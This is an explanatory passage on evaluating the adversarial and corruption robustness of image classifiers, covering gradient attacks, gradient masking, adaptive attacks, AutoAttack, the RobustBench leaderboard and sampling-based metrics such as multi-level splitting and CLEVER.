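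Training on web images raises the same problem on a larger scale. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of LAION-400M, a web collection used to train vision models, that easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures like those in ImageNet-C. Modern models' scores on ImageNet-C are bunched near the top, and nobody can tell from these scores whether the models generalise better or have seen the test conditions before.

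How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. Foggy images can still show how well a camera system will cope with fog, and having learned from fog is an advantage there. But the same score is poor evidence of how the system will handle unanticipated kinds of damage.

For that second purpose, Li and colleagues built LAION-C from six distortions that are very unlikely to occur on the web. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of other small pictures, one covers it with stickers, and one cuts it into bent vertical lines. The others add digital glitches, overlapping geometric shapes, or a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Each distortion has five levels of intensity, and models must sort the images into 16 broad classes such as "dog" and "boat". LAION-C is further from the web data than ImageNet-C by a standard measure of distance between image collections (about 70 against 40).

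A large vision model that scored 99.8% on the undistorted images got 24.6% right with stickers, 45.2% with mosaics and 88.2% with the checkerboard. After training on the same distortions, it reached 67.4% with stickers and 80.6% with mosaics, so the distortions had not destroyed the pictures.

Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. The best of 58 vision models clearly beat the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and the checkerboard. The two were about equal on the other three distortions, although people beat every model on the most severe vertical lines. This is a large change from 2019, when Hendrycks and Dietterich called classifiers "decidedly subhuman" at coping with corruption. The models and the people often failed on different images, which suggests that the models reach their results in a different way. However, the best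 model may differ from one distortion to another, and people might have done better with more time.

The distortions were also difficult for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024 that accept both images and text. Their developers have since released much stronger models, so these results are a poor guide to the vision-language models of late 2026.

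## Tests with adversarial attacks

Fog, blur and a move to a new hospital are changes that nobody chose in order to cause errors. An adversarial attack is a search for the change that does the most harm. Within the perturbation set around an input x, the attacker looks for the altered input x′ with the lowest margin:

minimise margin(x′) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

If the lowest margin is below zero, the label flips and x′ is an adversarial example. Finding the exact minimum would show whether the classifier is locally robust at a given input, but in general nobody can do this for large networks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Attacks therefore search for the minimum approximately, and some do this much better than others.

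Most published tests are white-box, meaning the attacker knows the network's design and weights. A black-box attacker sees only the network's outputs. Since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, resisting a well-run white-box attack is stronger evidence of robustness. The perturbation set and the attacker's knowledge make up the threat model.

### One step along the gradient

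A small photograph has 3,072 values, too many to try every combination of changes. Attackers instead use the gradient of the loss, a quantity that is large when the network is wrong. The gradient is a list of numbers that shows how fast the loss rises as each input value increases. The software that trains neural networks routinely computes such gradients, so an attack is easy to set up.

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues derived from their linear explanation of adversarial examples:

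x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L(x, y) is the loss for the correct label y, ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input x, and "sign" replaces each number in the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. Each input value with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by ε in the direction that increases the loss.

For the example network, let the loss be the negative of the margin. Near (1, 0.5) the margin is 2 × x2, so the gradient of the loss is (0, −2) and its sign is (0, −1). With ε = 0.6, one step gives

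x′ = (1, 0.5) + 0.6 × (0, −1) = (1, −0.1)

The margin at this point is −0.2, so the label has flipped.

The step reaches the worst case here because the margin is linear in the inputs along the step's path, so its lowest value is 1 − 2ε. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the method to a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

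In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so one big step can overshoot or go in a poor direction. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method was designed to be fast, not to find the best adversarial example.

### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

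The step size α is usually smaller than ε. The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves a point that has left the perturbation set back to the nearest point inside it. For ℓ∞ this just means clipping each value so that it stays within ε of the original. An attack typically runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
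3. Take a step of size α and clip the result.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, often between 20 and 1,000.
5. Start again from another random point, and keep the most harmful result.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much the starting point affects PGD by running it from 100,000 random points for each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but the final losses for each image were similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would do much better than PGD. This was reasonable for their own networks, but it does not hold for every network.

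PGD fails even on the example network at the input (1, 2). The scores there are A = 3 and B = 0, and the robustness radius is 2, because x2 must fall below zero for the label to flip. For ε = 2.1, an adversarial example therefore exists. The ReLU in score B outputs zero at this input, so the margin is x1 + x2, and PGD with small steps lowers both inputs equally until both scores are zero. The gradient is also zero there, so the attack stops at a tie, without flipping the label. Lowering x2 alone would have worked, since (1, −0.1) is in the perturbation set and has the label B.

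The attack never succeeds when it starts from (1, 2), but random starts solve the problem in this case. If x1 is greater than x2 at the starting point, the attack lowers only x2 and succeeds. About 29% of the perturbation set meets this condition, so ten random starts find an adversarial example about 97% of the time.

A failed attack does not prove that a classifier is robust, because the search may have missed an adversarial example. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that a single successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, whereas establishing the claim requires showing that no attack can succeed.

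### Gradient masking

A defence is a change to a network or its training meant to make the network more robust. Some defences only spoil the gradients that attackers use to find adversarial examples, but the examples still exist. This is called gradient masking, and it can happen by accident.

Multiplying both scores of the example network by 1,000 leaves the label at every input unchanged, so the network is exactly as robust as before. But many attacks use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. At (1, 0.5) the scores are now 1,500 and 500, and the probability of class B is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss is proportional to that probability, so it is also zero. An attack that starts at (1, 0.5) therefore never moves, and at ε = 0.6 the tester would wrongly record that the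 defence succeeded.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a published CIFAR-10 network whose clean accuracy was 81.3%. Its accuracy was 79.7% under an attack that used cross-entropy, but 40.2% under a set of stronger attacks. Dividing the network's scores by a constant made cross-entropy attacks far more effective.

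Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning masking that results from a defence's design. They completely circumvented six of these and partially circumvented the seventh, always within the threat model chosen in the original paper.

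They identified three causes and a remedy for each:

| What spoils the gradient | Remedy for the attacker |
|---|---|
| A step such as rounding, which has no useful slope | Run the network as usual, but compute the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced that step |
| Random changes to the input or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| A very long chain of computation, which makes gradients vanish or explode | Rewrite the problem in terms of other variables, so that the chain drops out |

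One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000 with ten levels. Its developers reported 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0% by using a smooth substitute for the encoding. Another defence randomly resized and padded each image, and its developers had called an attack over all the random choices "computationally impossible". Averaging the gradient over random draws reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

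Athalye and colleagues also list five signs of masking:

- Single-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box attacks.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation size still fail on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger ε does not make the attack more successful.

The rescaled example network shows the fourth sign, because random noise flips its label in 8.3% of draws while the cross-entropy attack never does. These signs are good reasons to suspect masking, but their absence is weak evidence against it. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it does not cover every case of masking. They are mainly concerned with defences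 that inject random noise into the network.

### Adaptive attacks

Testers counter masking with an adaptive attack, which they design after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences published with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

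The tests were still too weak. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, almost all of which had an adaptive test, and circumvented every one without needing new techniques. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. The researchers sent their findings to the developers of all thirteen defences. One group did not reply, and the others agreed that the attacks worked.

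The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input alter which values survive, so the loss jumps between plateaus, and the gradient on one plateau is little help in predicting the loss on the next. The developers had run attacks of 20 to 40 steps without restarts and reported 50% accuracy for their best network. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging gradients at 20,000 random points around each input, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

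Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples. It added random noise to each input and rejected the input if the scores shifted too much, and its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks at 8/255. Standard PGD pushes the network to extreme confidence in a wrong class, which makes its results easy to spot. Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary image x* of another class and looked for a change that gave the altered image the same scores:

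minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x*)‖₂²

Here z is the list of scores. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the inputs it produced. When the attack also averaged over the random noise, the detector caught none.

In a proper adaptive test, the tester should attack the whole system, including any step that cleans up the input, and find out which component the defence depends on. A higher value of the loss must mean that the attack is closer to success, and if the gradient of the loss is unreliable, the tester should try methods that don't need one. Running a strong attack for longer does not replace these steps. Athalye and colleagues add that a robustness claim should not rely on limits on an attacker's computing time. If an attack succeeds equally often on two networks but takes ten seconds on the first and one second on the second, the first is no more robust.

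Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. AI agents may change this. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a 2025 benchmark in which the best agent broke 75% of simplified exercises but only 13% of real defence code, while a stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real code. These models date from 2025, and current ones can probably do better.

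### Adversarial training

The two ICLR 2018 defences that Athalye and colleagues could not break both used adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples instead of, or as well as, ordinary ones. Mądry and colleagues express it as two nested problems:

minimise over θ: the average over training examples (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here, θ is the network's weights and δ is the change to the input. The inner maximum finds the change that most increases the loss, and the outer minimum finds the weights that minimize the loss on inputs changed this way. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each batch of training images, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. The developer must rerun the attack on every batch throughout training because the most harmful changes depend on the current weights.

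Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier on adversarial examples from their single-step attack, which cut its error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 90%, because most random changes barely affect the loss and so give the network little to learn from.

Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy against PGD on CIFAR-10 and 89% on MNIST. They found that larger networks did better, and they argue that a robust decision boundary is more complicated than one that only separates the clean images. When Croce and Hein tested the CIFAR-10 network three years later with much stronger attacks, its robust accuracy fell only from a reported 47.0% to 44.0%.

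Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, because PGD only approximates the inner maximum. If the attack used in training is weak, the network may learn to resist little beyond that attack. This happened with the combination of thermometer encoding and adversarial training. The original paper reported 80% accuracy under attack, but the attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30%, less than the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone. Talluri reports that even TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, can mask gradients with some choices of batch size and learning rate.

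Adversarial training also takes much more computation than standard training. Each PGD step takes about as much as an ordinary weight update, so training with ten steps takes roughly eleven times as much in total. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as still robust in tests, but says that it scales poorly with model size and does not transfer to threat models outside training. Talluri cites a benchmark of 16 networks, nine types of attack and 20 attack strengths, in which the networks did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging type.

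### The four parts of AutoAttack

Testing every defence with a custom attack takes skill and time, and the result depends on who does it. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to adjust. Each attack is meant to work where others fail. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence.

The first attack is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, run with the cross-entropy loss. It starts with large steps of 2ε to explore the perturbation set. At several checkpoints, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stopped improving. A step size that does not suit the network is a common cause of bad tests, and this adjustment removes it.

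The second uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − highest score of any other class) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. The numerator is the margin. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 scales the numerator and denominator equally and leaves the loss unchanged, which prevents the kind of masking described above. The loss needs at least three classes, so it cannot be applied to the example network. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, with a separate run towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.

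The third part, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label, rather than for the largest loss within ε. It repeatedly treats the decision boundary as flat and moves towards it. It still uses gradients, but it can work on some networks where gradient masking makes PGD fail.

Square Attack, the last part, uses only the network's output scores, so spoiled gradients cannot affect it. It tries random changes to the input, keeps those that help the attack, and stops after 5,000 queries to the network.

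AutoAttack counts an image as fooled if any of its four attacks succeeds. This matters because different attacks often fool different images. If two attacks each fool 30 out of 100 images, but only 10 images are fooled by both, robust accuracy is 70% under each attack alone and 50% under the two together.

Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 networks show why they did not rely on one attack. The networks are named after the first author of the paper that introduced them, the perturbation limit is 8/255 or very close to it, and a lower figure means a stronger attack:

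| Network | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Pang | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Chan | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| Xiao | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

On the adversarially trained Mądry network, the three gradient attacks give similar results. On the others, a tester who chose the wrong attack would have overestimated robustness by 60 to 90 points. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. They measured lower robustness than published for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for eight.

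The upper bound on the robust accuracy of the Xiao network, which uses k-winners-take-all, fell with successive attacks. Its developers reported 52.4%, and AutoAttack lowered it to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one and got 7.4%. A custom attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced the robust accuracy of a network with the same defence to 0.16%.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness by smaller amounts on other networks. Talluri describes a 2020s attack that corrects for imbalanced gradients, which occur when one term of the loss dominates and steers the search in a poor direction. The attack gave lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks.

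### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues launched it in 2020 because there were thousands of papers on adversarial examples but no reliable way to tell which defences worked. The leaderboard fixes the maximum perturbation at 8/255 in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. It ranks robustness to common corruptions separately.

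The leaderboard accepts only networks that AutoAttack can test fairly. They must have generally nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. These rules exclude many defences that work mainly by masking, but they may also exclude some good ones. Croce and colleagues say they will relax the rules if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded networks.

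To be listed on the leaderboard, developers must publish a paper and share the network's weights, and the maintainers run AutoAttack themselves. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished, because a black-box attack should not beat a white-box one. Outsiders can submit results from stronger attacks, and the leaderboard then lists the lowest known accuracy.

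The best CIFAR-10 network in the ℓ∞ ranking had a robust accuracy of 66.56% in 2021. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best in July 2026 was MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, a very large network with 75.28% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 93.6%, about six points below that of the best ordinary network. At this limit, an attacker can still fool this network on roughly a fifth of the images that it otherwise classifies correctly.

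Bunzel's averages over the 186 networks in four rankings are much lower than the records:

| Images and limit | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

None of these networks dates from after 2024, so progress on the leaderboard has either slowed or moved elsewhere.

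In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report ImageNet accuracy for four strong networks, which they took from an earlier benchmark and checked themselves. The best, Swin-L, had 79.7% accuracy on clean images, 63.9% under PGD with 100 steps, and 62.3% under AutoAttack. ResNet-101, an older design, had 71.0%, 46.5% and 42.2%. These results come from 1,000 images, so chance could shift each figure by about three points. They show that PGD is a fairly good test of adversarially trained networks, though it overestimated robustness by up to 4.3 points relative to AutoAttack.

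Reznik and colleagues then used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which pairs of these networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network matched people's choices on its own pictures about half the time, as guessing would, while the majority view of other people matched them 85% to 87% of the time. So a network that resists small pixel changes may still have very different category boundaries from people. The leaderboard was not meant to measure this difference, but readers can easily infer more from a robustness score than the perturbation set supports.

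The standard limit is also disputed. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters images so much that simple detectors catch nearly all of them, and that such attacks are therefore unrealistic. This finding does not show that the detectors would catch an attacker who knows about them, and detectors have a poor record against such attackers. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* recounts that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed detection methods with adaptive attacks, years before the thirteen defences of 2020.

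### Fixed limits, smallest changes and curves

A leaderboard score describes robustness at one value of ε. A minimum-distance attack instead looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The best-known example is the attack by Carlini and Wagner, which Tramèr and colleagues write as

maximise over x′: L(x′, y) − λ × ‖x′ − x‖ₚ

The number λ sets how heavily the attack penalises large changes. The attacker repeats the search with different values of λ to find the smallest change that still works.

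These two kinds of attack correspond to the closed and open questions in the ISO/IEC standard. For the example network at (1, 0.5), a fixed-limit attack fails at 0.4 and succeeds at 0.6. A good minimum-distance attack returns a distance just above 0.5, while a poor one might return 0.57. The returned distance is always an upper bound on the robustness radius, because a smaller harmful change may exist.

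The smallest distances for a whole test set give a curve of robust accuracy against ε. Take again the ten test inputs with x1 = 1 and x2 running from 0.1 to 1.0. The radius of each is equal to its x2, so the curve falls steadily:

| ε | 0 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 100% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 0% |

A curve shows whether a network fails suddenly or gradually beyond the perturbation limit it was trained for. The curves for two networks can also cross, in which case their ranking depends on the choice of ε.

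Plotting accuracy against ε also helps check the attack. A true worst-case curve can never rise as ε grows, and for images it must eventually fall to chance level or below. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker may change each by up to 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network must then give them all the same label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy cannot exceed 10%. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had failed this check in its own paper, where the developers' attacks did not bring accuracy on MNIST to zero even at ε = 0.5.

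### Faulty attack software and unequal budgets

Faulty software can give a tester the wrong result even with the right attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports on AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Many libraries contain rewritten attacks that nobody has checked against the original code, and some of these crashed under certain conditions or handled class labels incorrectly.

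For each image, AttackBench takes the smallest harmful change that any of the attacks on a network found, which gives a combined curve of the lowest known robust accuracy at every ε. It scores each attack by the area between that attack's curve and the combined one. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the combined curve.

On CIFAR-10, the self-adjusting PGD attack from AutoAttack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Someone who tested a network with the weaker version would have greatly overestimated its robustness. A simple precaution is to run the software first on a public network whose robust accuracy is known.

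Some attacks also look better in direct comparisons because they use more computation, restarting many times or searching internally for good settings. Croce and Hein found one case where extra computation fully made up for a less refined method. A developer's own test, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, gave a robust accuracy 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's. AttackBench gives every attack the same number of passes through the network and keeps the best result found along the way, whereas many libraries return only the last one.

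Equal budgets allow a fair comparison of attacks, but they are the wrong rule for judging a network because a real attacker can keep searching. A tester with limited resources can use AttackBench to choose an efficient attack, then run it until more steps and restarts no longer lower the network's accuracy. Even then, the attack may have stalled for the same reasons as attacks on k-winners-take-all. AttackBench's combined curve would also overstate robustness if every attack in the collection missed the same adversarial examples.

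## Stability scores estimated by sampling

A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust, and proofs take too long for many large networks. Several other metrics require neither a successful attack nor a proof. Most of them measure how the network responds to randomly sampled inputs near the original.

### Failure probability and its confidence limit

The most direct of these metrics is the failure probability, which is the chance that a random perturbation flips the label. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, propose it as a measure of how robust a network is, because a verifier that finds one counterexample gives no idea how common such inputs are:

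failure probability = P(margin(X) < 0), where X is a random input from a stated noise distribution

For the example network at (1, 0.5), the failure probability is 8.3% under uniform noise of size 0.6. Failure probability depends on the chosen noise distribution, just as local robustness depends on the chosen perturbation set.

The simplest estimate is the share of random draws that fail. If 83 of 1,000 noisy inputs flip the label, the estimate is 8.3%. Its standard error is √(0.083 × 0.917 / 1,000), or about 0.9 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 6.6% to 10.0%.

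That formula is unusable when the sample contains no failures, because it gives an error of zero. If the true failure probability is p, the chance that n independent draws produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A thousand draws without a failure therefore give a 95% upper limit of 0.3%, and lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million draws. The rule holds for a network of any size or design, as long as the draws are independent and come from the stated distribution.

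An upper limit of this kind does not rule out an attack. At ε = 0.505, the example network fails with probability 0.005/1.01, or 0.5%. A tester who draws 200 noisy inputs will see no failure 37% of the time and will then correctly report a limit of 1.5%, even though an attacker can flip the label every time.

The gap between the effects of noise and attacks is far wider when there are many inputs, because random changes mostly cancel out. For example, suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 equally weighted inputs, and an attacker who changes each by ε can move the margin by twice the amount needed to flip the label. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that uniform noise of size ε flips the label is below 10⁻¹⁶⁶, so no realistic number of random draws would reveal the weakness.

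### Multi-level splitting

Simple sampling is wasteful when failures are rare, because almost every draw is a success. Estimating a failure probability p with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100/p draws. Webb and colleagues instead use multi-level splitting, a technique that dates from 1951. It breaks one rare event into a chain of common ones:

P(margin < 0) = P(margin < L₁) × P(margin < L₂, given margin < L₁) × … × P(margin < 0, given the last level)

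The levels L₁, L₂ and so on are decreasing values of the margin. The procedure chooses them as it runs:

1. Draw N noisy inputs and calculate the margin of each.
2. Set the next level so that the lowest tenth of the margins fall below it. If that level would be negative, use zero.
3. Record the share of inputs below the level, and discard the rest.
4. Copy the surviving inputs at random until there are N again.
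5. Move each copy by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the perturbation set or raises the margin above the level.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the recorded shares.

The example network at ε = 0.505 needs three rounds. In the first, the lowest tenth of the inputs have x2 below 0.096, so the level is set at a margin of 0.192. In the second, the lowest tenth of those have x2 below about 0.005, so the next level is 0.010. In the third, 49.5% of the inputs have a negative margin. The product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.495, or 0.5%, as before.

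Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated and the other 328 could not. Splitting found violations of all 172 and of none of the 328. Simple sampling missed the eight rarest violations even with ten billion draws. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for simple sampling.

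The method also worked on an image classifier with about two million weights. Its estimates agreed with those from simple sampling wherever failures were common enough to check. Inputs with more dimensions required more random steps per round, because with too few steps the copies remain too similar to one another and the estimate is less accurate.

Another experiment followed an MNIST network through training meant to make it provably robust up to ε = 0.1. Its failure probability at ε = 0.2 fell as training went on, but at ε = 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 passes through the training data, a difference that a test at a single ε would have missed.

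If no failure exists, the level never reaches zero and the procedure would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the estimate falls below a floor, which was e⁻²⁵⁰ (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹) in the MNIST experiment, and report the estimate as zero. The linear classifier above would pass even this test, although an attacker could fool it easily. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be the wrong one when there is a capable attacker.

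### A pass-or-fail test with few evaluations

Webb and colleagues do not give a confidence limit for their estimates. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) supply one in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* by turning splitting into a test. The tester first chooses a critical failure probability and an acceptable risk of passing a network whose failure probability exceeds it.

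Their version can run with only two samples. At each step, it deletes the sample with the highest margin and replaces it with a randomly altered copy of another sample. The copy must have a lower margin than the deleted sample. The network fails the test if all the samples have negative margins within a set number of steps, and passes otherwise.

With N samples, each step lowers the natural logarithm of the remaining probability by 1/N on average. Reaching a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ means lowering the logarithm by 23, which takes about 46 steps with two samples. Tit and colleagues require 64 steps to keep the risk of a wrong pass at 1%. Each step takes about 50 evaluations of the network, for a total of 3,200. Simple sampling would need 46 billion draws without a failure to give the same assurance. Lowering the critical probability to 10⁻³⁰ raises the requirement to only 167 steps.

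This assurance is weaker than the 3/n rule in that it assumes each replacement is independent of the other samples, which is only approximately true after 50 random moves. In *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, Tit, Furon and Rousset later guided the sampling with gradients, which earlier methods had ignored even though they were readily available.

The draft third part of the ISO/IEC standard (2025) includes both approaches. The tester must set the critical probability in advance, and the system counts as robust if its failure probability is below that value. The draft notes that these methods are not sound, because they can pass a network that has a rare failure.

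### CLEVER: the margin divided by the steepest slope

Failure probability measures how common failures are, but a tester may want to know how far away the nearest one is. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced a score called CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) that estimates this distance without an attack. If the margin is 1 and can fall by at most 2 per unit of change, the label cannot flip until the change exceeds 0.5. For a predicted class c, the score is:

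CLEVER = the smallest value of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L_j over all other classes j, capped at R

Here L_j is the steepest slope of f_c − f_j within a distance R of the input. When distance is measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the slope at a point is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because a perturbation can change every input value at once.

At (1, 0.5), the gradient of the example network's margin is (0, 2), so the slope is 2. Where x2 is larger than x1, the gradient is (1, 1) and the slope is again 2. The score at (1, 0.5) is therefore 1/2 = 0.5, which equals the true radius. At (1, 2), the margin is 3 and the score is 1.5, but the true radius is 2. The score is lower than the radius because a change of 1.5 can bring the margin to zero without making it negative.

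With the true L_j, the score would be a guaranteed lower bound on the robustness radius. Some methods calculate a guaranteed upper limit on the slope, but CLEVER only estimates the maximum. The steepest slope among a finite number of random points is usually below the true maximum, and underestimating the maximum makes the score too high.

Weng and colleagues correct for this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points and keep the steepest slope from each batch. Under certain conditions, the maxima of large batches follow one of three types of distribution. They fit the one with a finite upper end, the reverse Weibull, to the 500 maxima and use its end point as the estimate of L_j. The fit passed a standard statistical test for nearly all the images, though this does not show that the estimated end point is correct.

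The score requires 512,000 gradients for each image and each rival class. For ImageNet, Weng and colleagues calculated it only for selected rival classes. On the smaller datasets, they compared the full score with the smallest ℓ2 change that the Carlini–Wagner attack found:

| Network | Attack, average distance | CLEVER, average |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.113 | 0.819 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.500 | 0.721 |
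| MNIST, convolutional with bounded ReLU | 1.337 | 0.833 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.253 | 0.219 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.195 | 0.072 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional with bounded ReLU | 0.159 | 0.045 |

The attack distance is an upper bound on the true radius, so a good lower estimate should fall below it, and every average CLEVER score does. The scores and attack distances don't always rank the networks in the same order. On MNIST, the convolutional network has the largest attack distance of the three but the lowest score. Either the attack missed closer adversarial examples on that network, or CLEVER underestimates its radius more than the others'.

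Averages also hide errors on single images. For Inception-v3, a large ImageNet network, the score was higher than the size of a successful attack on up to 25% of images. The score was therefore wrong as a lower bound for those images, although Weng and colleagues report that most of the differences were fairly small. For two other ImageNet networks, the share was at most 4%.

### The dispute over gradient masking

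*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) argues that CLEVER has the same weakness as gradient-based attacks. Its counterexample is a network that first rounds its inputs to fixed levels. The network's output then changes only in jumps and is flat at almost every point, so random sampling finds slopes of zero and the CLEVER score is as high as it can be.

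If the example network rounds both inputs to the nearest 0.01, its true radius at (1, 0.5) only changes from 0.5 to 0.505. But every sampled slope is zero, so the CLEVER score rises to its cap R, which was 5 in Weng and colleagues' experiments.

CLEVER's theory excludes functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow also replaces each jump with a very steep ramp, which the theory allows. If the ramps cover a billionth of the range of each input, 512,000 samples on the example network will almost certainly miss them. He adds that computers round all numbers, so no real network strictly meets the theory's condition, and that CLEVER gives no warning when rounding has spoiled its estimate.

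Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that they intend CLEVER for developers who can see inside the network. It uses the raw class scores, which avoids the vanishing gradients that extreme probabilities cause. Sampling many points also helps avoid small regions where the gradient is misleading. If the network has a rounding step, the developer can do as attackers do and calculate the gradient as if the step were not there.

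In a test on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet network, two kinds of preprocessing that mask gradients did not inflate the score. With the most likely wrong class as the rival, the average score was 0.142 without preprocessing, 0.102 with colours reduced to 3 bits, and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

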